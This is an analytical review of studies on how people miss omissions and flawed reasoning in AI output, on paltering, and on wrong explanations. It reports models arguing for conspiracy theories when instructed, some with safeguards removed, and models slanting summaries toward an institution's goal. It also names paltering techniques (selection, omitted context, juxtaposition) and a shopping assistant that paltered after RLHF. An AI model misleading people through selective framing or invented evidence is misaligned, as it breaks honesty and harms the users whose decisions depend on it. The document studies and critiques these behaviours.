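Participants answered whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They said yes for 39.4% of chains with an omission, 69.0% with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail. They also said yes for 15.5% of clean chains. These false alarms matter because a reader who calls everything an error would catch every flaw without any skill. Signal detection theory, which psychologists also apply to belief bias, separates the ability to tell flawed from clean from the readiness to say "error". Its measure of ability,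 called sensitivity, is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where the hit rate is the share of flawed chains that readers flagged, and $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. For omissions,

$$d' = z(0.394) - z(0.155) \approx -0.27 + 1.02 = 0.75.$$

The same calculation gives a sensitivity of about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. All the sensitivities here are calculated from the reported rates. A reader who cannot tell flawed chains from clean ones has a sensitivity of 0. If half of the chains were flawed and readers had no bias towards either answer, they would be right about 65% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.75 and about 77% of the time with a sensitivity of 1.5.

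This order makes sense because a reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and participants could check an invented detail against the picture in front of them, but an omission leaves nothing on the page to compare. Outside the experiment, people often have nothing to check an invented detail against. Someone who asks a chatbot about a court case they haven't read can't tell that a detail is made up, so 66.3% is probably too high for invented details in general.

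The figure for omissions may understate how many readers noticed them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Anyone who saw a man in the picture walk past the till would fill in the missing premise. The question could also have misled participants, because a missing step is not a factual error and many people wouldn't call it a logical one. A reader might therefore notice the gap and still answer no.

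### The verdict outweighs the reasoning

People flagged more errors when the verdict was wrong than when it was right: 48% of omissions compared with 31%, 82% of contradictions compared with 55%, and 78% of invented details compared with 51%. Park and colleagues think this suggests that people examine the reasoning less when they accept the outcome, much as the selective scrutiny account would predict.

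The false alarms complicate that interpretation. Participants flagged errors in only 4% of clean chains with a correct verdict, but in 27% of those with a wrong one. Sensitivity to omissions was therefore higher when the verdict was correct (about 1.3) than when it was wrong (about 0.6). The difference was in the same direction but smaller for contradictions and invented details. These results suggest that people who saw a correct verdict could still tell flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, but were less willing to call anything an error.

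There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The 4% amounts to about four people, so a few different answers would change it. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct, because a supposedly clean chain can't be sound if the verdict it leads to is wrong. The experiment does establish that readers miss more flawed chains when the verdict is acceptable. About seven in ten people missed an omission in that case.

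The verdict also affected trust more than the reasoning did. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements without human review. With clean reasoning, changing the verdict from right to wrong lowered the average from 4.45 to 1.97. Flawed reasoning with the right verdict lowered it less, to 3.72 with an omission, 3.10 with a contradiction and 3.02 with an invented detail. The versions were assigned at random, so these differences are effects of the versions rather than of differences between participants.

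People who reported no error also tended to trust the system more (the correlation between flagging an error and trust was −0.45), and those who trusted it more tended to agree with the verdict (correlation 0.82). These correlations don't show which comes first. People who trust the system may look less closely, or people may lose trust when they find an error.

Park and colleagues also counted how often people missed an error and still relied on the output, which meant scoring 5 or more for either agreement or trust. This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of invented details. Nearly all of the difference arises because people missed omissions more often. Among those who missed a flaw, the share who relied on the output was about 45% for omissions, 47% for contradictions and 39% for invented details.

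The share for omissions is uncertain. In an appendix to the same paper, it is 42% with a right verdict and 35% with a wrong one, which can't average to 27.5%. In both versions, the share for omissions is well above those for the other flaws. Not all of this is over-reliance, because half of the verdicts were right. A person who misses a gap in the argument and agrees with a right verdict has reached a reasonable view on bad grounds, which does no harm until the same kind of reasoning leads to a wrong verdict.

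### Confident wording

The same experiment varied the tone by having GPT-4 reword each chain without changing its content. It used confident words like "definitely" and "clearly", tentative words like "might" and "perhaps", or milder ones like "likely". Confident wording made people report fewer errors. The share who reported an error fell from 38.3% under neutral wording to 31.2% when the verdict was right, and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it was wrong. The drop was largest for omissions, at up to 10 points.

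Confident wording made people less likely to say that something was wrong, but it hardly changed their agreement or trust. Average trust in reasoning chains with a right verdict was 3.58 with neutral wording and 3.54 with confident wording.

It is also unclear whether the tone made readers worse at finding flaws. The averages by tone match the rates in the main results only if they include the clean chains, so some of the drop in reported errors could be a drop in false alarms. Without separate false-alarm rates for each tone, nobody can compute the sensitivity. Hedged wording, which Park and colleagues recommend to encourage scrutiny, did no better than neutral wording. People reported errors in 36.4% of hedged chains with a right verdict and 61.5% of those with a wrong one, both slightly below the neutral figures.

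### A model judge on the same chains

If people miss omissions, a developer might have a model read the reasoning instead. Park and colleagues gave a model judge the same kinds of chains with three instructions. The first was the general question that people had answered. The second added definitions of the three flaws and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to check for a missing premise that the verdict needed. The table below shows sensitivity in brackets.

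| Reader and instruction | Clean chains flagged | Omissions | Contradictions | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, general question | 15.5% | 39.4% (0.75) | 69.0% (1.51) | 66.3% (1.44) |
| Model, general question | 20% | 31% (0.35) | 75% (1.52) | 82% (1.76) |
| Model, with definitions | 20% | 79% (1.65) | 98% (2.90) | 99% (3.17) |
| Model, told to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% (1.28) | 82% (0.92) | 80% (0.84) |

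When asked only whether an argument contained an error, the model was worse than people at finding omissions and at least as good at finding the other flaws. People also tended to miss omissions, so a person and a model asked only that question may both accept the same incomplete argument.

Adding definitions to the instructions raised the share of omissions the judge caught from 31% to 79%, with no extra false alarms. The judge evidently could detect most of the gaps but did not count them as errors until the instructions said to. The same could be true of people, who never saw the definitions. If so, their 39.4% reflects the question they were asked as well as their ability. Repeating the human experiment with definitions would show how much the question affected their result.

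When instructed to look for missing premises, the judge found more of the omissions but also flagged half of the clean chains, and it got worse at finding contradictions and invented details. Almost any everyday argument leaves something out, so a judge looking for gaps will find them in good reasoning too. Park and colleagues add that an operator can tell a judge to look for a particular flaw only after thinking of it, and the flaws that most need catching are often ones nobody anticipated.

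### How often models leave steps out

Flaws that people miss are a bigger problem if models also commonly produce them, and Park and colleagues argue that this is true of omissions. They had six models that work with images explain their moral judgements, and used a model judge to label the flaws. Omissions almost certainly made up 56–68% of the errors. The paper gives that figure as a share of the chains profiled, but it can't be a share of all chains, because the judge found flaws in only 23% of chains from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025. If the 56–68% applies to GPT-5.2's errors, the judge found an omission in between 13% and 16% of that model's chains.

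Even that may be much too high. The judge used the instruction with definitions, under which it flagged 20% of chains that people had verified as clean. If it was equally trigger-happy with GPT-5.2's chains, most of the 23% were false alarms. Let $p$ be the true share of flawed chains, and suppose that the judge catches 79% of them, its rate for omissions. Then

$$0.23 = 0.79\,p + 0.20\,(1-p), \quad \text{which gives } p \approx 0.05.$$

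When a different prompt told GPT-5.2 to stick to what was visible or stated, the judged rate fell to 19%, below the judge's false-alarm rate on clean chains. The calculation is rough, since the judge may behave differently on chains that GPT-5.2 wrote, and each prompt covered only 50 scenarios. Still, the evidence that omissions are common in recent models' output is weaker than the evidence that people overlook them.

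The experiment planted one flaw in each chain, and all the questions were about everyday morality. Real chains can have several flaws, or subtler ones. Moral questions about pictures also encourage people to rely on their own reaction to the scene, which probably makes the verdict matter more than it would for, say, a tax calculation. Each participant read only one chain and had no stake in the answer, so the results don't show how someone would read advice about their own health.

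### Explanations for false news

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people resist an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. They had GPT-3, a much older model, complete the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because" for real and fake news headlines. They call an explanation deceptive if it argues that a true headline is false or a false one is true, regardless of the model's intentions.

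Such explanations can consist largely of facts. The researchers imagine an assistant defending a headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The assistant mentions lyophilization and chromatography, which manufacturers do use to make vaccines. No evidence shows that either causes significant emissions, but a reader who looks them up will find that they exist.

In the experiment, 589 people rated 20 headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI system's label, with or without an explanation depending on their group, and could revise the rating. Adding up the coefficients of the published regression gives these average ratings:

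| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label alone | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Wrong label alone | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The wrong label misled people more than the explanation did. The label raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01, and adding an explanation increased each effect by about a quarter of a point. In a parallel experiment with trivia statements, explaining the wrong labels had no clear additional effect. Many people apparently accepted the system's label without needing an explanation.

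Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as a valid or invalid argument for its label. A valid explanation for a wrong label must contain a false premise, while an invalid one may or may not. Comparing the two kinds therefore helps show whether readers notice when a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given.

Readers discounted invalid explanations to some extent. For false headlines, a wrong label raised belief by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid and by 0.57 when it was invalid, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The 0.57-point rise contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion section that invalid explanations of false headlines had no effect on people. For true headlines, validity made practically no difference, with belief averaging 2.48 after a valid deceptive explanation and 2.46 after an invalid one. Validity had no significant effect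 for trivia either.

This is fairly weak evidence that people can defend themselves by spotting bad logic. Each of the 28 headlines had one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to believe. The regression table also lists 11,780 ratings, the total for the headline experiment, so it may include people who saw no explanation, even though the text describes an analysis restricted to those who did.

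Analytical thinking and self-rated knowledge did little to protect people from deceptive explanations. A higher score on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers made no significant difference to the explanations' effect. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more affected by its deceptive explanation. Because they rated their own knowledge, this result may reflect overconfidence more than expertise.

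### Who the reader thinks wrote it

A reader's standards can also depend on who they believe wrote an argument. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories, 16 of which contained a logical fallacy. They told each participant that the comments came from a person, an AI system, a person with AI assistance or an AI system with human assistance, or gave no information about the author. Every group saw the same comments, and participants rated the logical accuracy of each one from 1 to 5.

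Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84, and the label barely affected them. It had a large effect on the fallacious ones:

| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None given | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

A fallacy lowered a comment's score by about 1.4 points when the comment had no label, but by only about 0.5 when it was labelled as written by a human. An AI label made little difference compared with no label, so the effect is best described as leniency towards people rather than suspicion of machines. The lenient groups also finished faster, in about 25 minutes rather than 28, and gave the commenter higher trust ratings. They were about as confident in their judgements as the groups that saw AI labels.

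This is mildly good news for someone reading a chatbot's answer directly, because they know the source and apply the stricter standard. The risk is greater when a colleague pastes the chatbot's argument into a report under their own name. Participants took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean that a machine had polished a person's ideas, although the label would look the same if the machine had supplied the reasoning. They forgave fallacies in arguments with that label as readily as they forgave a human's.

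Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels biased people but made almost no difference to the models' ratings. However, the models distinguished less sharply between sound and fallacious comments than people who saw no label. The gap between average ratings for the two kinds of comment was about 1.4 points for those people, 1.24 for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude.

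All of the participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and half of the comments they saw contained one. People scrolling through a news site have no such warning and presumably notice fewer fallacies. The participants still gave relatively high ratings to false dilemmas and hasty generalizations, while the models rated appeals to nature and tradition too highly.

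## Misleading conclusions built from true statements

Readers miss omissions more often than contradictions or invented details. A writer who wants to mislead them can exploit this by paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is Bill Clinton's January 1998 statement about Monica Lewinsky that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true, but many viewers took him to mean that there had never been one.

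Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. The seller of a car with a faulty transmission might truthfully say that it has started every morning this winter, leading the buyer to think it runs well. This differs from the two kinds of lie that psychologists usually distinguish. The seller would lie by commission by saying that the transmission works great, and by omission by never mentioning the fault. In the negotiations that Rogers and colleagues studied, people who paltered did about as well as people who lied by commission, and found their deception easier to justify. Counterparts who learned the truth judged the two about equally unethical.

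A Harvard investigation found that Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In *Living #49*, Many Co-Authors' public record of who collected this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that she helped with only one pilot study, and the fourth doesn't know. The definition of paltering doesn't depend on the experiments.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for an AI system to palter, or mislead with true statements. A recruiter in Rogers and colleagues' paper uses all three. He has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and wants her to think she has rivals. He tells her that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. This is *selection*, because he picks the figures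 that suggest competition. He also omits *context* by not telling her that none of the others turned out to be suitable. Finally, he uses *juxtaposition* by mentioning the other applicants while negotiating her offer, which leads Claire to infer that one of them could take the job.

The recruiter's premises are all true but the conclusion is false, as in the screening argument. A clinic that advertises its five-year survival rate despite knowing about lead-time bias is also paltering. Models can palter without being instructed to mislead, as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant did after RLHF.

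### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested how well a model can promote a false belief and how much this depends on false claims. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to ten messages with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

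In Study 1, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with its safeguards removed. They told it to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. Study 2 used the same instructions with the model's normal safeguards. Study 3 also had the normal safeguards, but the researchers withdrew the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments.

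To check whether the model followed its instructions, another model with web access scored each checkable claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The table counts a claim as false if it scored below 40.

| Study | Side the model argued | Average accuracy of claims | False claims | Belief moved towards that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no safeguards | For the theory | 65.0 | 26.5% | 13.6 points |
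| | Against it | 77.2 | 11.8% | 12.1 points |
| 2: normal safeguards | For the theory | 67.5 | 22.8% | 11.9 points |
| | Against it | 87.0 | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| 3: accurate claims only | For the theory | 85.6 | 5.9% | 4.6 points |
| | Against it | 89.9 | 4.0% | 11.0 points |

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, and it did so in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all. It often started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. In the other 85.2%, the model did argue for the theory but kept only 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, or about 7.6 points. Together these give

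$$0.852 \times 7.6 + 0.148 \times (-14.4) \approx 4.3,$$

which is close to the measured 4.6. If the model had argued for the theory every time, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4 of the 7 points lost, and the failures to argue for the theory account for the other 3. In their discussion, Costello and colleagues put the drop down largely to the failures, but their own figures give the two causes about equal weight.

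Participants were not randomly assigned between Studies 2 and 3. The researchers recruited a separate sample for each study, with an average age of 59 in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3, and they did not preregister Study 3. They also withdrew the permission to invent evidence at the same time as they added the accuracy instruction, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Still, the people in Study 3 don't seem to have been harder to persuade in general, because arguing against a theory worked about as well on them as on the earlier groups. Within Study 3, where assignment was random, arguing for a theory was clearly less effective than arguing against it.

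### How much of the persuasion came from true claims

Costello and colleagues interpret the remaining 4.6 points as the effect of paltering. That is plausible but hard to establish, because the model also made some false claims, and a single one could be what convinces someone. It made about twelve checkable claims per conversation, of which 5.9% were false, or roughly two false claims for every three conversations. Pure paltering may be uncommon even when a model is told to be accurate.

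A better test is to look only at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In Study 2, belief in the theory rose by 11.5 points in those conversations, compared with 11.9 across all conversations. In Study 3, it rose by 5.1 points, compared with 4.6. The rise was noticeably smaller only in Study 1, at 10.7 points compared with 13.6. If the model had depended on false claims to persuade people, its most accurate conversations should have been much less persuasive than the rest.

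This result has its own weaknesses. The researchers ran the analysis after seeing the data, on groups of only 94 to 132 people, and they did not assign accuracy at random. Some theories have more true facts in their favour than others, so conversations about those theories could be both more accurate and more persuasive. That would hide any benefit the model got from lying in other conversations.

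In the first two studies, people did not seem to think less of the model when it misled them. In Study 1, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against, and they said that it told them more they hadn't heard before when it argued for the theory. Study 2 gave similar results, possibly because participants in these studies had picked theories they half believed, so a model that argued for the theory was partly agreeing with them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies, counting only conversations in which the model argued its assigned side, overall ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for the model that argued against the theory. Their abstract mentions only the higher ratings for the model that argued for it. It is therefore unclear whether people prefer an AI system that misleads them.

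### The same facts, presented to suit a goal

Many organisations want a chatbot to make their product look good. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how such a goal affects a model's summary of a fixed set of facts. Each of its 160 scenarios involves a decision, such as whether a family should join a health plan, and includes six facts, three that favour what an institution wants and three that count against it. For each scenario, twelve model set-ups each wrote two summaries of the facts. One prompt asked only for a concise summary to support the decision. The other gave the model a role and a goal, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join, but never told it to mislead anyone.

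The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The neutral summaries contained 99.6% of the unfavourable facts and the summaries written for a goal contained 98.5%. The larger changes were in the order and the wording. To measure order, the researchers took every pair of one favourable fact $f^+$ and one unfavourable fact $f^-$ that appeared in both summaries. They scored a summary 1 for that pair if the favourable fact came first, 0 if it came second and ½ if both first appeared in the same sentence. The effect of the goal is the average difference:

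$$D_{\text{ord}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(f^+,f^-)\in C}\left[s_{\text{goal}}(f^+,f^-) - s_{\text{neutral}}(f^+,f^-)\right]$$

where $C$ is the set of pairs and $s$ is the score. The average over the models was 0.106, which means that the goal moved the favourable fact ahead in a net 11 or so of every 100 pairs. For wording, a model judge gave each mention of a fact 1 if the phrasing favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average rose by 0.20, and every model shifted in the same direction.

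In the health plan scenario, the neutral summary listed a family's maximum yearly payment as $8,900, with a warning that this was high. The summary written to increase enrolment called it "just $8,900" and described the plan's refusal to pay for out-of-network care, except in listed emergencies, as an "emergency safety net". These changes left the facts intact, but the summary also claimed that the restriction keeps premiums low, which was not among the facts. It therefore mixed paltering with an unsupported claim.

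A higher score does not always mean that a summary misleads, since a summary can put the benefits first and still be fair. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair had been written for a goal. Among the 25 pairs with the highest scores, they judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest scores. Nobody made a decision based on these summaries, so the study shows how models change their presentation but not how much that changes what people do.

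The effect was strongest in scenarios about media, workplaces and finance, and close to zero for most models in legal scenarios. When the researchers told two small models to cover every fact and not to soften or amplify any of them, the shift in wording fell by nearly two-thirds.

### Medical analyses that turn right answers wrong

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) use "rhetorical misalignment" for cases in which a model presents information in a way that leads people to a worse decision than the information supports. They measured the decisions of 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience, using sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. Participants answered a question, read a model's analysis of it and could then change their answer.

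The analyses raised accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 answers, but they also turned some right answers wrong. This happened to an average of 2.81% of answers across eight models, ranging from none for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small model based on Llama.

This 2.81% includes cases in which the model itself chose the wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how often true statements mislead people. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so when the model was right. The 5.6% is a closer measure. Cheng and colleagues also checked the factual claims in the analyses and report that four of the larger models rarely made false claims. The smaller models did so more often, but the paper doesn't give the rates.

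An accurate remark can lead someone astray. In one example, a question concerned a patient who had earwax but could hear well. A participant had the right answer but dropped it because the analysis mentioned that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. That was possible, but nothing about the patient suggested it.

It's harder to say how much of the 5.6% was due to the way the models presented their claims. Some people change a right answer whenever they get a second look at a question, and the study had no group that reconsidered without an analysis. It also had no group that read the same claims in neutral wording. In 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers could classify, participants said in effect that they had deferred to the AI system as an authority. They might have done the same if it had given only an answer, as many people in Danry and colleagues' headline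 experiment did.

To isolate wording, Cheng and colleagues had the models write analyses from a single pool of claims and used another model to simulate two readers, one who weighs evidence carefully and one with common human biases. The biased reader did up to six percentage points worse with text from the smaller models, but the difference was under one point for the larger ones. However, the careful reader was right 93.6% of the time with Gemini's text and only 74.9% with text from one of the small models. A careful reader should do equally well with both texts if they contain the same information, so the small model had probably lost or garbled some of it. The experiment therefore doesn't separate wording from content as cleanly as intended.

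### Why checking each claim is not enough

Suppose six true facts bear on whether a theory is correct. Three of them each double the odds that it is, and the other three each halve the odds. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all six ends up where they started, at 50%. Someone who hears only the three favourable facts ends up at odds of

$$2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8 \text{ to } 1,$$

or about 89%. A fact-checker who examines those three statements will find that all of them are true.

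FActScore checks each statement separately, so deleting a true statement or moving it to the end does not change the verdict on the others. If six facts are true and three are favourable, an answer that gives only those three would score 100%, as would an answer that gives all six. Users could allow for the selection if they knew about it, as people do with advertisements, but someone who believes a chatbot is a neutral adviser has no reason to.

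One response is to check for missing facts as well. This would catch the one-sided selection above if the checker has a list of the relevant facts. But it would miss most of the summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected, because nearly all of them included all six facts.

Another approach is to check the conclusion instead of the premises. Costello and colleagues' fact-checking model correctly rated most of the conspiracy theories it checked as false, even though many of the claims in their favour were true. But this approach works only when someone states the conclusion and reliable sources have already established whether it is true. The recruiter never says that he has other suitable candidates, and no reference work covers whether a particular family should join a particular health plan.

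Correcting such arguments is difficult for the same reason. After the conversations in Study 2, a second model told participants what was false in the case for the theory, and belief dropped by 15.4 points, to slightly below its level before the conversations. That model had many false claims to rebut, but to correct an argument made of true statements, it would have to supply the context that the argument left out.

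### What developers' rules forbid

Some developers have written rules that cover false impressions as well as false statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training. It tells Claude not to lie or actively deceive people, including by deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing.

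OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Under the versions published in 2025, a model should not, by default, mislead users by saying things it knows to be untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The second part would cover the recruiter's silence about his other candidates. It may not cover a summary that includes every fact but softens the bad ones, since such a summary withholds nothing.

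A written rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. In Study 4, Costello and colleagues told four of the most capable models of the time to argue for conspiracy theories, again with permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Argued for the theory | Change in belief in the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
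| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

Of the three models that usually complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and had the largest effect on belief. The models differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but it fits the other evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on how many claims are false.

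GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, so a developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions. However, the experiment tested for outright lies, and a model that refuses to lie could still mislead with true statements. Giannouris and colleagues' test is closer to ordinary commercial use. It included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but no Claude model. When GPT-5.4 had a goal, it kept more than 99% of the unfavourable facts but still shifted its wording towards that goal by 0.20, about the average for the twelve models.

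## Right answers with wrong explanations

An AI system can also do the reverse of paltering and support a right answer with a wrong explanation, as in false-positive solutions. This can do harm even though the user ends up with the right answer, because the user may apply the faulty reasoning to another case. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct. Someone who learns the method from that example will cancel the twos in 12/24 and also get 1/4, although the answer is 1/2.

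A wrong explanation can also do immediate harm if readers find it unconvincing and reject the right answer along with it. Readers who believe the explanation tend to keep the right answer, but they may remember the wrong explanation. An experiment that measures only the immediate decision misses the harm to these readers.

### Rejecting a right answer

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied how explainable AI (XAI), meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs, affects people's immediate decisions. In the experiment, 136 people each identified twelve birds from photographs, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and explanation. The system was right about six birds and wrong about six, and in each set of six, three explanations were right and three were wrong. Based on a short test, 83 participants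 were classed as experts and 53 as novices.

Some participants read a one-sentence explanation. For one bird, the system correctly answered "Cerulean Warbler" but described a small bird with a white belly and a grey head, which that species doesn't have. The other participants saw the three photographs the system rated most similar to the bird. Morrison and colleagues counted this explanation as wrong if at least two of the photographs showed a different species from the one the system had named.

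The table shows how often people whose first answer was wrong switched to the system's right answer:

| Reader and type of explanation | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, photographs | 91% | 65% |
| Novices, text | 89% | 86% |
| Experts, photographs | 56% | 40% |

The drop was clearly significant only among novices who saw photographs (p = 0.01). The evidence for a drop was weaker among experts with photographs (p = 0.10), and the drop among novices with text could easily be chance (p = 0.68). For experts with text, the two rates were 43% and 50%, but the paper is inconsistent about which rate goes with which kind of explanation.

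Readers could probably see that the photographs were wrong, because in 90% of the cases where a right answer came with wrong photographs, the three photographs didn't all show the same species. But a novice who reads that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head has no way of knowing that this is a mistake. Novices therefore accepted the right answer almost as often with wrong text as with right text. Some may also have come to believe the wrong description, but the study did not test what people remembered.

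Wrong explanations also lowered novices' overall accuracy, from about 49% to 43% in one group and 37% in the other. According to the paper, the larger drop came with text, but it may well have come with photographs. The percentages in the paper's table correspond to whole numbers of birds only if either the two groups' accuracies or their sizes were swapped.

Mismatched photographs helped experts when the system's answer was wrong. Experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the photographs were mismatched, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the species the system had named. The matching photographs apparently made the wrong answer more persuasive. A visibly bad explanation makes people doubt the system's answer, which helps when the answer is wrong but hurts when it is right.

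Morrison and colleagues also varied the wording from "definitely" to "might be", which had no measurable effect on whether people followed the system. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports on a bird study of the same size and design, and adds that the effect of each type of explanation depends partly on whether a person prefers verbal or visual information.

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles, which people can in principle check for themselves, to 22 master's students in AI, along with a mock-up of ChatGPT that gave prepared replies. The system answered 13 puzzles correctly. It gave correct explanations for seven of these answers and irrelevant ones for the other six. One puzzle asked which word did not belong with the others. The system correctly chose "flowers", but explained that the remaining words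 were colours. The real reason is that they are all names of flowers.

Students scored lower when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a correct one (p < 0.001). If you drew one student's score at random from each condition, the score with correct explanations would be higher about 79% of the time. The effect was larger for weaker students (p = 0.04). Students' confidence did not differ significantly (p = 0.086), and Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading.

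That inference doesn't fit the scores well. The system's answer was right, so students who believed the explanation and followed the advice would have got the puzzle right. Lower scores mean that some students rejected the answer, perhaps because the explanation made them doubt it. Alternatively, the puzzles with misleading explanations may have been harder, since the two conditions used different puzzles. The researchers call the study exploratory because it was small.

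### What people can do afterwards

To find out whether people learn a wrong lesson from an AI system, an experiment has to test them again without it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, did this with 160 Americans, who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. After reading a description of the three styles, they classified six buildings alone, then twelve with AI help, and then six more alone.

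The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to each of four groups. One group got no help, another saw only the AI system's answer, and the other two saw the answer with either a right or a wrong explanation. The answer was always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, which were at most three sentences long. The wrong ones described features of the other styles, and the researchers made sure readers could not catch the error just by looking at the picture.

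At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two human coders. The table's figures for accuracy before help are calculated from the published gains.

| Group | Accuracy before help | With help | Alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
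| Answer only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The immediate effect resembles Morrison and colleagues' result. The system's answers were all correct, so people could have scored 100% by copying them. Those who saw wrong explanations overrode more of the answers and scored 6.5 points lower than those who saw right explanations (p = 0.021), but they did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the answers. Much of the 6.5-point gap may therefore come from right explanations helping people rather than wrong ones hurting them.

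The evidence on later performance is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Spitzer and colleagues write in the abstract that wrong explanations impaired people's procedural knowledge, meaning their ability to do the task, but in the results section they say that the data do not support this hypothesis. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower afterwards than people who had seen right ones, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). Other papers, including *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), have repeated the stronger claim.

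Even the 9.2 points probably overstate the harm, because the group with right explanations was already 6.7 points ahead before either group had any help. With help, that group improved by 13.7 points and the group with wrong explanations by 11.2. The difference of 2.5 points is about one building for every seven people. A study with 40 people in each group could easily miss a moderate effect, but these results give little reason to believe the effect is large.

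The group that saw only answers improved by 13.8 points, about as much as the group with right explanations. People seem to have learned mainly from seeing twelve correctly labeled buildings, and the labels were the same whatever the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in accuracy when the help ended. It was largest after wrong explanations, at 22.7 points, but the group that saw only answers dropped almost as much, by 22.5 points. Most of the drop reflects the loss of a system whose answers were always right.

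The participants' own descriptions are better evidence that people absorb wrong reasons. On these descriptions, those who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen only answers (just significant after correction, p = 0.046). They also scored lower than people who had seen right explanations, but not significantly (p = 0.104). They had become better at naming the styles but gave worse accounts of what distinguishes them. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, after the finding in psychology that false information received after an event can distort people's memory of it.

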